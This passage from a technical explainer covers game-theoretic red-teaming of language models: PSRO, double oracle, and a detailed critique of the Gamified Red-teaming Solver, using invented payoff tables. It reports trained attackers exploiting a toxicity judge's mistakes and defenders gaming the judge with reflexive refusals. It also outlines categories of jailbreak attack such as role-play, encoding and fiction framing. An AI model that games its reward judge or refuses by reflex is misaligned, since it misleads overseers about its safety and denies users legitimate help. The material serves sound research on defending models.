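The rule also identifies copies only by their scores, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect differences between tasks that don't affect the results. A translation attack that happened to succeed 10% of the time against D1 and 50% against D2 would count as a copy of role-play. This is harmless when scoring D1 and D2 but matters more when training D3, which might resist one of the two attacks and not the other.

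### When several equilibria exist

Exact copies are one reason why a table can have more than one equilibrium, but it can happen without them. Suppose the pool gains a translation attack that succeeds 20% of the time against D1 and 35% against D2. Against the defenders' 0.6/0.4 mixture it earns $0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 35 = 26$, the same as role-play and encoding. The attackers can now mix all three, and every set of weights of the form

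$$\text{role-play } 0.2 - \tfrac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{encoding } 0.8 - \tfrac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{translation } t, \qquad 0 \le t \le 0.4,$$

is part of an equilibrium. At one end the attackers use role-play 20% of the time and never use translation. At the other they use translation 40% of the time and never use role-play.

Having several equilibria doesn't harm the players in a zero-sum game, because all the equilibria have the same value, 26% here. Each side can choose its mixture independently, since any equilibrium attack mixture forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium defence mixture. Blends of a side's equilibrium mixtures are also equilibrium mixtures, so they form a connected set.

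The choice matters for training because D3 would learn about role-play from one set of weights and about translation from another. The simplex method returns one of the two ends of the optimal range, and even the order of the rows may determine which one.

Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest *entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. Only one equilibrium has the highest entropy, so the answer no longer depends on the software. In the example, this rule gives role-play a weight of 0.08, encoding 0.68 and translation 0.24, so training includes all three attacks. The rule also divides weight equally among exact copies of a policy. To find this equilibrium, a developer first solves the linear program for the value of the game and then maximises entropy among the weights that achieve that value. Policies that no equilibrium uses,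 such as plain requests, still get zero weight.

These advantages depend on the game being zero-sum. If the developer also penalises the defender for refusing harmless requests, and the attacker gains nothing from those refusals, one side's loss is no longer the other's gain. Different equilibria can then have different values, the linear program no longer applies, and no known algorithm finds an equilibrium efficiently in every case. Maximum entropy also loses its resistance to copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. In the highest-entropy equilibrium, each driver swerves eleven times out of twelve. Adding a duplicate of "go straight" makes this the lowest-entropy equilibrium, so the rule selects a different outcome even though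 the drivers have no new options.

Every rule in this section uses only results from policies already in the pool, which limits it even in a zero-sum game. Developers can use the weights to decide which policy to train and add next. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that, for any such rule used this way, there is a game in which the growing pool either never contains an equilibrium or contains one only after it includes every policy in the game.

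## Growing the pool: policy-space response oracles

No set of mixing weights will reveal a weakness in the defenders that no attacker in the pool exploits. The developer has to train a new attacker to find the weakness and a new defender to repair it. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) is a loop that uses the mixing weights to decide what to train next. It is based on an older algorithm for games too large to write down as a table.

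### Double oracle

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) describes a robot that must cross a building while an opponent tries to watch it with hidden sensors. The robot has too many possible routes to list, but given the probability of each sensor position, a shortest-path program quickly finds the best route. McMahan and colleagues call such a program an *oracle*, which takes the opponent's mixture and returns a best response. Their *double oracle* algorithm uses one oracle for each side.

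1. Start with one policy on each side.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game.
3. For each side, compute a best response to the other side's mixture, choosing from every policy in the full game.
4. Add both responses to the pools and return to step 2. If neither response is new, stop.

Suppose for a moment that the invented table of three attackers and two defenders is the full game, and start with role-play and D1.

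| Round | Attacker pool | Defender pool | Best attack on the defenders' mixture | Best defence against the attackers' mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-play | D1 | Encoding, 30% | D1, 10% |
| 2 | Role-play, encoding | D1 | Encoding, 30% | D2, 20% |
| 3 | Role-play, encoding | D1, D2 | Role-play or encoding, 26% | D1 or D2, 26% |

As in fictitious play, the rates in the last two columns bound the value of the game, so the developer can stop early once the two rates are close. They meet at 26% in round 3, without plain requests ever entering the pool. Linear programming gave the same value for the whole table.

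The proof that double oracle reaches an equilibrium is short. Every round except the last adds at least one new policy, and a finite game has finitely many policies, so the algorithm must stop. When it stops, each side's best response from the full game is already in its pool. The mixtures $p$ and $q$ are an equilibrium of the pool, so these responses cannot improve on them:

$$\max_{i} V(i,q) \;=\; V(p,q) \;=\; \min_{j} V(p,j),$$

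where $i$ and $j$ range over every attacker and defender in the full game. That is the definition of a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

The proof does not guarantee that double oracle finishes quickly. In rock-paper-scissors, it has to add all three moves, but in practice it often stops long before it has added every move. On one of McMahan and colleagues' maps, with 328 possible sensor placements, it finished in 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, so its pool held fewer than 50 of the placements. Solving the whole game directly took 104 seconds. But Zhang and Sandholm proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds in games that unfold over several moves. For one broad class of these games, in which players see only part of what is happening, the result holds however the algorithm breaks ties.

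A message of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take $10^{500}$ forms. A guarantee that the algorithm will stop after trying them all therefore has no practical value, and the algorithm's usefulness depends on how much each round adds.

### The PSRO loop

PSRO replaces the exact oracle with reinforcement learning. In red-teaming terms, the algorithm that Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017 runs as follows.

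1. Run every attacker against every defender and fill in the payoff table.
2. Apply a meta-solver to get mixing weights for both sides.
3. Train a new defender. In each training episode, draw an attacker according to the attackers' weights. Train a new attacker against the defenders in the same way.
4. Add both to the pools, measure the missing entries in the table and go back to step 2.

The opponents in step 3 stay frozen while the new policy trains, so the policy learns in a stable environment. If both sides learned at once, each would be adapting to an opponent that kept changing.

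In their survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) list three ways PSRO generalises double oracle: its weights can come from any meta-solver, its responses can be approximate, and its payoffs are estimated from simulation. They also trace the idea of a pool to research on co-evolution, in which competing populations evolve together. Researchers in that field found that a population could lose a trait that seemed useless and later need it again, so they kept archives of old strategies.

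Lanctot and colleagues showed that the loop contains several familiar training methods, depending on the weights:

| Weights on the other side's policies | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All on the newest finished policy | Iterated best response |
| All on the policy still in training | Independent reinforcement learning |
| Equal on all finished policies | Fictitious play |
| Nash equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

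Iterated best response and independent reinforcement learning both train against the latest opponent, which stays fixed in the first and keeps changing in the second. Tava's experiment falls in between because it updates the attacker twice against the current defender and then updates the defender once. Equal weights give fictitious play only if the developer keeps duplicate policies in the pool, as explained in the previous section.

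Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much players overfit when they learn only against each other. They trained pairs of players in a simple laser-tag game, then matched players from separate runs that differed only in their random seed. The combined reward fell by 34% on one map and 72% on another. With a parallel version of PSRO, the drops were 5.5% and 15%. These players were small networks in a grid world, but a defender trained against only one attacker could fail in the same way when it faces others.

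### One round on the invented table

The developer now trains D3 on the Nash weights from the previous section, 0.2 role-play and 0.8 encoding, and measures it against each attacker. The last column shows the results, which are invented, like the rest of the table.

| Attacker | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 10 | 50 | 8 |
| Encoding | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Plain request | 5 | 8 | 11 |

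On the mixture it trained against, D3 averages $0.2\times8+0.8\times6 = 6.4$, a large improvement on the 26 that D1 and D2 both average. But its training included no plain requests, and it handles them worse than D1 or D2.

Solving the new table gives weights of 0 for role-play, 0.2 for encoding and 0.8 for plain requests. Against these, D1 averages $0.2\times30+0.8\times5 = 10$, D3 averages $0.2\times6+0.8\times11 = 10$ and D2 averages 10.4. The defenders' mixture is one-sixth D1 and five-sixths D3, and the value of the game falls from 26 to 10. The next defender would therefore train on plain requests, which D3 was never trained on, four-fifths of the time. It would not train on role-play, though, and might get worse at resisting it. With Nash weights, PSRO can correct such gaps only after a defender has developed them.

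PSRO also trains an attacker in the same round, against the defenders' old mixture of 0.6 D1 and 0.4 D2. Suppose this attacker learns to present requests as fiction and succeeds 40% of the time against D1, 35% against D2 and 25% against D3. Fiction is now the best attack on D3 and D3 is the best defence against it, so the equilibrium puts all the weight on these two, with an attack success rate of 25%. The next round is therefore latest-opponent training, even though the developer chose Nash weights.

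### When the best response is a fine-tuned language model

The convergence proof assumes that the oracle returns a best response, but a fine-tuning run returns whatever model exists when training ends. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) face this problem with attackers and defenders of computer networks. They accept a policy as an approximate best response after its training converges or after a fixed number of steps. To save computing time, they also let each policy act on only a few devices. They show that if this restriction causes a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the per-step discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that bound is $100\varepsilon$.

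PSRO can still converge when its responses are only approximate. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with Nash weights reaches an equilibrium of a finite game if training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever a side could do better. But this chance can be very small, and the usual way of training language model attackers makes it smaller as the defenders get better.

Tava and Bullwinkel et al. both use forms of group-relative policy optimisation. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same harmful request and learns from how each attack's reward compares with the group's average. Tava used groups of 16 and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all 16 attacks fail, their rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attack succeeds with probability $s$, all 16 fail with probability $(1-s)^{16}$, which is 52% when $s$ is 4% and 92%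 when $s$ is 0.5%. Early in Tava's runs, when about 4% of attacks succeeded, the attacker could learn from only 39% of groups.

A new attacker in PSRO faces defenders that have trained against earlier attackers, so it may well start in this position. Older, weaker defenders in the mixture would give it some successes to learn from, but they would also let it earn reward by rediscovering old attacks. Active Attacks avoids that by showing each restarted attacker only the newest defender.

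Even a successful training run may produce an attacker that repeats one prompt. Such an attacker can still be a best response, because against a fixed mixture of defenders, some single prompt always scores at least as well as any mixture of prompts. Double oracle would add that prompt to the pool and find another in the next round. But when each new attacker requires a full training run, the developer needs every one to contribute a family of attacks.

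*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains its attacker, like the GFlowNet attacker described earlier, to write prompts in proportion to their rewards. This makes the prompts more varied, but the attacker is no longer a best response. If two prompts earn 0.9 and 0.3, the attacker uses the better one three-quarters of the time and averages 0.75, when it could have earned 0.9 by always using the better one. Where the variety bonus in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* worked, it also slightly lowered the attacker's success on the tasks it trained on. This is probably a good tradeoff for red-teaming, but the convergence theorem for double oracle does not cover it.

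In double oracle, the game is solved when neither side finds a new strategy, but in PSRO, a new attacker that copies an old one may mean either that no better attack exists or only that training failed to find one. Bighashdel and colleagues use the term *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium* for a result that no available training run could improve on, and they quote this interpretation of it: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

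The payoff table is approximate too, because each entry comes from a limited number of attempts. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) gives a rare proof that covers this problem. It uses double oracle to plan ranger patrols against poachers and shows that the result is close to an equilibrium with high probability, even though the payoffs are estimated from samples. The proof requires the number of samples per estimate to grow slightly faster than the cube of the round number. It also assumes that extra patrolling brings diminishing returns, which makes the rangers' best response easy to compute accurately. Fine-tuning a language model does not guarantee an accurate best response. Even the patrol experiments used a fixed 500 samples instead of the growing number the theorem requires.

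### Exploitability inside and outside the pool

A Nash equilibrium of the payoff table has zero exploitability inside the pool, even if the pool is weak. Its exploitability in the full game is a harder test.

In the invented example, the equilibrium of the original table had a value of 26%. The fiction attacker then succeeded 38% of the time against the defenders' mixture, a gain of 12 points for the attacker. D3 held the attackers' mixture to 6.4%, a gain of 19.6 points for the defender. Adding the two gains shows that the original equilibrium had an exploitability of at least 31.6 points in the full game. The true figure could be higher, since better training might have produced a stronger attacker or defender. Bighashdel and colleagues also note that learned responses give only a lower bound on exploitability. A low estimate may mean that the pool is strong or that the new attacker trained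 badly.

Adding policies can increase full-game exploitability. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which both players choose from the same three strategies. The second strategy beats the first by 1 point, and the third beats the second by 2. If both pools contain only the first strategy, each player can gain 1 point by switching to the second, so exploitability is 2. Double oracle adds the second strategy, and the new equilibrium puts all the weight on it. Each player can now gain 2 points by switching to the third, so exploitability rises to 4. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) adds that the increase before convergence can be arbitrarily large. This matters for red-teaming because no developer will run the loop to convergence.

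The pool in this example contains a less exploitable mixture than its equilibrium. If both players use the first strategy two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, exploitability is 4/3. *Anytime PSRO*, McAleer and colleagues' variant, searches for such mixtures. For each side, it sets up a game in which that side may use only its pool but the opponent may use any strategy. In practice, it trains an opponent continuously while adjusting the pool's weights in response. With exact calculations, exploitability never rises from one round to the next. The reinforcement learning version doesn't guarantee this, though exploitability tended not to rise in the experiments.

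If fiction and D3 are the only policies outside the original invented pools, the least exploitable attack mixture is 0.2 encoding and 0.8 plain requests, which succeeds at least 10% of the time against every defender. The least exploitable defence is one-third D1 and two-thirds D2, which limits every attacker to a success rate of at most 36.7%. The gap between these two rates is 26.7 percentage points, compared with 31.6 for the Nash weights.

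When a pool grows, every earlier mixture remains available, so the exploitability of the *best* mixture can never rise, whichever meta-solver the developer uses. Bighashdel and colleagues credit this point to Wang and colleagues, who conclude that steady improvement on this measure does not by itself justify Anytime PSRO's choice of weights. The measure is still useful for comparing pools because it does not depend on the rule used to build them.

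### Global PSRO

Zhang and colleagues call this measure *population exploitability* and use it to choose the next policy. For an attacker pool $A$ and a defender pool $D$, it is

$$\text{PE}(A,D) = \min_{p,\,q}\; \frac{1}{2}\Big[\max_{i} V(i,q) - \min_{j} V(p,j)\Big],$$

where $p$ uses only attackers in $A$, $q$ uses only defenders in $D$, and $i$ and $j$ range over the full game. The half appears because Zhang and colleagues average the two sides' possible gains, whereas exploitability in the earlier examples is their sum. A value of zero means that the pools contain an equilibrium of the full game. The original invented pools have a population exploitability of $26.7/2$, or about 13.3 points.

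Zhang and colleagues also proved that a better-informed choice of weights can avoid many of the rounds needed in some of the worst-case games from the end of the previous section. If the equilibrium uses $S$ policies, this choice reaches it within $S+2$ rounds, but it requires knowing the payoffs of policies that the developer has not yet trained.

Global PSRO tests several candidates before adding one, to get some of this information. It starts with several mixtures over the current pool, one from a standard meta-solver and the rest chosen at random. It trains a response to each mixture, estimates what population exploitability would be if that response joined the pool, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. To make the estimates, it trains opponents against each enlarged pool, and it also adds the opponent trained against the chosen pool. One network plays all the candidates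 and another plays all the test opponents. Both take the mixture as an input, so the method does not need a separate network for every candidate.

On the invented pools, adding D3 alone would lower population exploitability from 13.3 to 7.5 points, and adding the fiction attacker alone would lower it to 5.8. The fiction attacker is therefore the better addition by this measure, which counts progress on both sides equally. A red-team developer might still prefer D3, because the developer releases only the defender. With D3, the highest attack success rate against the defenders' best mixture falls from 36.7% to 25%. Adding the fiction attacker leaves that rate unchanged until someone trains a defender against it.

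Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on card and dice games, training each method on the same amount of play. The largest game was 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. The table below shows their estimates of population exploitability (lower is better), averaged over four runs. AlphaRank is a meta-solver based on a model of evolution, and NeuPL is a version of PSRO that stores the whole pool in one network.

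| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL with AlphaRank | 0.244 | 0.132 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with Nash weights | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with uniform weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.366 |

Global PSRO started behind NeuPL with AlphaRank, but its final population exploitability was about a third of NeuPL's. Projected replicator dynamics, which Lanctot and colleagues found worked best in a small poker game, came last. Rewarding new policies for being different lowered final exploitability to 0.149 with uniform weights but raised it to 0.211 with Nash weights. In Kuhn poker, the smallest game, ordinary Nash weights did slightly better than Global PSRO, probably because a small pool already covers most of a game that small.

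Most of the method's advantage appears to come from the selection step, since it disappeared when Zhang and colleagues picked one of the same candidates at random. Replacing the estimates of population exploitability with exact values helped only a little, so the estimates were good enough in games small enough to compute exact values.

The estimates would be harder to trust with language models. Each one depends on a trained attacker finding a candidate pool's weaknesses, and an attacker that gets no reward or keeps repeating one prompt would make the pool look stronger than it is. Global PSRO would then favour defenders that its attackers had failed to learn to attack, even if other attacks would work on them.

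## The Gamified Red-teaming Solver and its results

In October 2023, Ma and colleagues posted what they believed was the first study to treat language model red-teaming as a game. They called the game the *Red Teaming Game*, which was also the paper's title until they changed it to *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They called their version of PSRO the *Gamified Red-teaming Solver* (GRTS). Both sides of the game use fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter StableLM chat model, which was small even for 2023, so the results are a poor guide to how well the method would protect a current model.

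Other researchers have since trained attackers and defenders in related ways. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) teach a red-team model to attack over several rounds of dialogue, as part of the Multi-Turn Safety Alignment framework. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026) reports a joint training method that made the defender more helpful and harder to attack. GRTS is the closest to the loop in the previous section because it keeps pools of past attackers and defenders and calculates weights over them.

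### A dialogue as a game

The attacker and the defender hold a conversation of three rounds, in each of which the defender receives one message and writes one reply. The first message comes from a fixed dataset of prompts, and the attacker writes the second and third after reading the conversation so far. The dataset prompt is meant to make the conversations differ, and Ma and colleagues compare it to the random starting position in other reinforcement learning tasks.

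A judge scores every reply for toxicity. In simplified notation, if $x_k$ is the message in round $k$, $y_k$ is the reply and $r$ is the judge's score, the two sides' payoffs are

$$U_{\text{attacker}} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} r(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k), \qquad U_{\text{defender}} = -\,U_{\text{attacker}}.$$

The game is therefore zero-sum. An attacker can accept a harmless reply in the second round if doing so makes a harmful reply more likely in the third, which an attacker limited to a single message cannot do.

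Ma and colleagues treat each trained model as one strategy instead of solving this game token by token, which would require searching the whole vocabulary at every step of every sentence. Playing every attacker against every defender then gives an ordinary payoff table, which PSRO can use.

The judge is another 3-billion-parameter model, which they trained on 300,000 entries of human-labelled safety data. It gives each reply a score. A score above zero means the reply is harmful, and a higher score means it is more harmful. Attack success rates are based on how many replies score above zero, while the payoffs, and therefore exploitability, are in units of the judge's score.

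### The algorithm step by step

In this section, a *round* is one exchange in a dialogue, and an *iteration* is one pass through the PSRO loop. GRTS runs as follows.

1. Put one model in each pool. The first attacker is a model fine-tuned on existing attack dialogues and safety data. The first defender is the StableLM chat model with no further training.
2. Set the mixing weights to uniform. With one model in each pool, each model gets a weight of 1.
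3. Play the attackers against the defenders and enter the judge's scores in the payoff table. Calculate exploitability and new weights.
4. Make a fresh copy of the first attacker. Draw opponents for it from the defender pool and hold three-round dialogues.
5. Score the replies with the judge and update the new attacker by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for diversity. Continue until its reward stops improving, which takes about 20,000 dialogues.
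6. Train a new defender in the same way, starting from a fresh copy of the first defender and drawing opponents from the attacker pool.
7. Add both models to the pools, measure the missing entries in the table, recalculate the weights and return to step 4.

Each new model starts from the same point as its predecessors and trains for about as long, so a late defender differs from an early one mainly in the opponents it trains against. Because it starts without what earlier defenders learned, it has to learn to resist every attacker in the pool from scratch. By the fifteenth iteration, the pool has fifteen attackers, and uniform weights divide 20,000 dialogues into about 1,300 with each.

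The reinforcement learning method in step 5 is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). It makes tokens that led to better results more likely but limits how far the model can move in one update. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, and let $A$ be an estimate of how much better the result was than expected. PPO maximises the average of

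$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

Ma and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3, so once a useful token has become 30% more likely in an update, raising its probability further does not improve the training objective.

A defender that cares only about toxicity scores can forget how to do anything else. To prevent this, the training objective has two further terms:

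$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r_D(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\log \pi(x)\big].$$

Here $r_D$ is the defender's reward, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $D$ is a set of ordinary text. As in attacker training, the term with $\beta = 0.04$ penalises drift from the starting model. The term with $\gamma = 8$ rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well.

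The diversity bonus addresses the opposite problem, an attacker that keeps repeating itself. It applies a function $f$ to each eigenvalue of a matrix of similarities between models' outputs and sums the results, $\sum_i f(\lambda_i)$. If $f$ rises quickly at first and then more slowly, the sum is larger when the outputs differ. For illustration, suppose there are two attackers and $f(\lambda) = \ln(1+\lambda)$. If their outputs are identical, every entry in the matrix is 1, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the sum is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If their outputs have nothing in common, both eigenvalues are 1 and the sum is $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$.

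Ma and colleagues found it hard to encourage variety in the defender's replies because refusing worked so well. They consider defence easier than attack for the same reason, and hoped that variety would help the attackers keep up.

### Which mixing weights the experiments used

Step 7 does not specify how to turn the table into weights, and the paper's descriptions of this differ. An early version has each new model train against a Nash equilibrium of the current pools. But its introduction mentions both Nash solvers and "uniform solvers by fictitious play", and its pseudocode specifies only that some meta-strategy comes from the payoff table.

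The latest version uses the PSRO code in OpenSpiel, an open-source library that offers several meta-solvers. The paper describes a new attacker as training against the entire existing population of defenders. Its formula for the training objective averages over opponents drawn from the population but does not give their weights. The separate pseudocode for exploitability takes a uniform mixture as input.

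The choice between uniform and Nash weights matters a great deal with pools of this size. After 15 iterations, each pool holds 16 models. Uniform sampling gives each model a weight of about 6%, including the untrained model from the start, while Nash weights could put all the weight on two or three. Anyone copying the method would have to guess which rule produced the published results, and that uncertainty alone makes the results weak evidence for Nash weights in particular.

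### How the attackers and defenders changed

Ma and colleagues played attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages and showed the resulting payoff table as a heatmap. The attack success rate in the first round fell from 52% to 1%. By the end of training, about 10% of attacks succeeded. Against the untrained defender, the last attacker succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the first.

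That last comparison is useful because either stronger defenders or weaker attackers could lower the success rate to 10%. The attackers clearly did not become weaker, at least against the original model, so most likely both sides improved and the defenders improved more.

The fall from 52% to 1% in the first round is less impressive than it looks. The first message comes from the dataset, so the attackers influence only the second and third rounds. The prompts also come from the set used in training, and the judge learned its standards from the same collection of safety data. The 1% rate shows that the defender learned to handle these prompts, but it may do worse on harmful requests from elsewhere.

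In an early version of the experiment, the defender's reward levelled off after about 6,000 prompts in those two rounds, compared with about 16,000 in the first. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the defender copes with automated attackers as well as with prompts prepared by people. It could also mean that the attackers' messages were less varied and so easier to learn. Refusing may also be easier for the defender after it has just refused once, because that refusal is now part of the conversation.

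Replies were also limited to between 30 and 50 tokens, a few sentences at most, both in training and in the matches between attackers and defenders. A defender that began cautiously and became harmful in its second paragraph would therefore be counted as safe. Mazeika and colleagues found that reply length alone can shift success rates considerably, so these rates are not comparable with those from tests that allow full answers.

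#### The number of rounds

Ma and colleagues also varied the length of the dialogues from one round to five while holding the total number of rounds at about 60,000, so the one-round setting had about 60,000 dialogues and the five-round setting had about 12,000. In their early experiments with one to three rounds, longer dialogues made the defender safer. Safety training still reduced helpfulness somewhat, but less with three rounds than with one or two.

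In the one-round setting, the only message comes from the dataset, so there is no learned attacker. Ma and colleagues point out that this is the usual form of safety training. The comparison between one round and three therefore changes both the length of the conversation and whether there is an opponent that adapts. Comparing two rounds with three would better isolate the effect of length.

#### Variety among the attacks

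Ma and colleagues sorted the attacks into 25 topics with help from GPT-4. Attackers tended to stay on a topic when they were succeeding and change it when they were not. Some attacks hid a harmful request inside a story, and others moved through several unrelated subjects before returning to a harmful one. A defender trained only on single messages would have had no practice with attacks that change subject this way.

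The evidence for variety is mixed, though. In an early version, the diversity of the attackers' messages fell somewhat during training, while diversity between rounds of the same dialogue rose. Ma and colleagues attributed the fall to the way earlier conversation limits what an attacker can sensibly write next, and noted that attackers explored single themes in more depth.

The measurements are weak. The latest version evaluates what it calls semantic diversity by counting short word sequences in each sentence and averaging the cosine between pairs of sentences. These counts capture wording rather than meaning, and wording can vary while the idea stays the same, as Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in their own attacker. A high cosine also means that two sentences are alike, so the pseudocode, taken literally, gives its highest diversity score to an attacker that always writes the same sentence.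 This may be an error in the write-up and not in the code. A plot of the attacks in five clusters adds little evidence, because the clustering method divides any data into as many groups as the user requests.

### What the exploitability curve measures

In the main result, exploitability fell 87% over 15 iterations, from 6.2 to about 0.8. Ma and colleagues interpret this as approaching a Nash equilibrium. They use the standard definition of exploitability, so what the drop means depends on which mixtures they measured and which models each side could switch to.

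The notes on the algorithm place the calculation after the payoff table is filled in, which suggests that the only possible switches are to models already in the pool. If so, the weights cannot have been Nash weights, because a Nash equilibrium of the table has, by definition, zero exploitability within the table. Uniform weights fit the numbers better, and the pseudocode for this calculation takes uniform weights as input.

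Under uniform weights, exploitability inside the pool can fall even if training achieves nothing after the first iteration. Suppose the untrained defender gives in to every attacker 50% of the time, and every later defender gives in 10% of the time. With $n$ defenders in the pool, the average success rate is

$$\frac{50 + 10(n-1)}{n} = 10 + \frac{40}{n}.$$

The defenders could reduce this to 10% by always using one of the later models, so exploitability is $40/n$. It falls from 20 points after the first iteration, when there are two defenders, to 2.5 points after the fifteenth, when there are sixteen. This drop by a factor of 8 occurs because the pool contains more copies of the same good defender, which dilute the weight on the bad one.

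The published curve fell by a factor of 7.75. The match with this example is probably a coincidence, and the heatmap shows that the attackers changed during training, while in the example they stay fixed. But dilution would produce a fall of about that size without any progress towards equilibrium, and the curve alone can't rule it out.

The other possibility is that each measurement used newly trained best responses from outside the pool. This would be a better test, but it would still give only a lower bound, as any estimate from learned responses does. One could check it by training several extra attackers with different methods at the end and measuring how much they gain against the final mixture of defenders.

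The figure of 0.8 is meaningful only within this experiment, whichever method produced the curve, because it depends on the scale of one judge's scores.

### Comparisons with a single opponent

Ma and colleagues compare GRTS with two simpler methods. One trains an attacker against a fixed, untrained defender. The other trains a defender against the first attacker, which is also fixed. Both use the same three-round dialogues and reinforcement learning settings. The attacker's training levels off after about as many dialogues as one GRTS model's does.

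Models from the GRTS pools did better against a range of opponents than models trained against a fixed opponent. The latter could do well against the opponent they trained on, but some lost immediately to others. Yun and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested their defenders on attackers they had not trained against. The comparison supports training against more than one opponent.

The comparison with the baselines is also close to a comparison between the first iteration of GRTS and the later ones. In the first iteration, each pool contains one model, so the new attacker trains against the untrained defender and the new defender trains against the first attacker. Apart from the diversity bonus, these two models are the baselines. Every GRTS model starts from the same point and trains for about the same length of time, so the later models' advantage probably comes from their opponents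 rather than from longer training, which makes the result more convincing.

But this does not show whether the mixing weights matter. A developer could get the same benefit by sampling the pool uniformly, and may have to if the experiments did so. Testing whether Nash weights help would require running the loop several times with the same number of iterations, changing only the meta-solver. One of those runs should use latest-opponent training, which would also help test the claim by Ma and colleagues that the game has cyclic payoffs. The baselines cannot replace that run because they never update the opponent.

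### Attacks on other models

An attacker that has learned only the peculiarities of one small model is of little use to anyone else, so Ma and colleagues tested two attackers from the pool, from iterations 5 and 12, on several open models. They compared both with the attacker trained on a fixed defender.

The attacker from iteration 12 was much stronger than the baseline, while the one from iteration 5 often only matched it. If the gain is real, most of it came after the fifth iteration, and a developer who could run only a few iterations might have seen no benefit on these models. The difference could also be luck, since reinforcement learning runs vary a good deal and each of these attackers came from one run.

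The method's output is a mixture over the whole pool, not either of these attackers, and the equilibrium argument applies only to that mixture. The mixture's success rate on another model is the weighted average of its members' rates, so it is lower than the best member's rate unless all the weight is on members that tie for best. If the attacker from iteration 12 has a small weight in the final mixture, its strength on other models is almost no evidence of the mixture's strength. A developer looking for the single strongest attack might reasonably ignore the weights and try every attacker in the pool, but that would be a reason to keep a pool, not evidence that solving the game helps.

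The attackers also wrote differently in the test. Language models choose each token at random, and a temperature setting like the one in softmax weighting controls how strongly they favour the most likely tokens. Ma and colleagues trained their attackers at a temperature of 1 but attacked other models at a temperature of 3, choosing among the 50 most likely tokens. At a temperature of 3, a token that was 20 times as likely as another becomes only about 2.7 times as likely ($20^{1/3}$). This probably made the messages more varied and less coherent, and it means the attackers' strategy in the test was not quite the one measured in the payoff table.

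### One judge for training and scoring

According to the latest version of the paper, the same kind of toxicity model that rewarded the attackers and defenders during training also evaluated them afterwards. An early version describes a larger judge for evaluation, based on a 7-billion-parameter model, but that model came from the same project as the training code. An attacker that learns to exploit the judge's mistakes would therefore also get better evaluation results.

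Direct evidence of such mistakes comes from a test in which Ma and colleagues set a trained attacker on three outside chat models. Its conversations centered on political news. It prompted the models for a headline about Donald Trump, and they produced ordinary-looking ones. The toxicity judge scored the three replies 15, 7 and 12, where anything above zero counts as harmful. Perspective, a widely used online detector for toxic text, flagged none of them.

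Ma and colleagues present this as an example of how standards of toxicity differ. A strict judge might classify the invented headlines as misinformation, but it is hard to find a harmless explanation for a score of 15. It seems more likely that the attacker found a topic the judge scores too harshly. This casts some doubt on the transfer results too, since the same judge decided which of those attacks succeeded. A second judge, or a sample checked by people, would have shown how many of the successes were of this kind.

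Another experiment tested how much the judge's quality affects training by running GRTS with two judges, one fitted to 30,000 entries and the other to 300,000. The judge trained on less data had overfitted, and its scores covered a much wider range. Training with it was less stable, and the models repeated themselves much more. The two runs used the same algorithm, so a poor judge can undo the variety that a pool should provide.

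The judge scored refusals too favorably, so defenders learned to open with a stock phrase about being an AI language model and then decline to answer. Ma and colleagues tried to stop this by filtering replies during scoring with a list of words and phrases that signal a refusal, but the defenders learned many other ways to refuse.

This exposes a problem with the game itself. If a refusal earned the lowest possible toxicity score against every message, a defender that always refused would be a best response to every attacker. All attackers would do equally well against it, so it would form a Nash equilibrium with any attack weights. Exploitability would be zero even though the model would be useless. The terms in the training objective that preserve ordinary language ability keep GRTS from this outcome, but they are not part of the zero-sum game whose equilibrium the method is meant to find.

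### The convergence proposition

Ma and colleagues give a proposition that GRTS converges to a Nash equilibrium. It concerns models that follow this rule:

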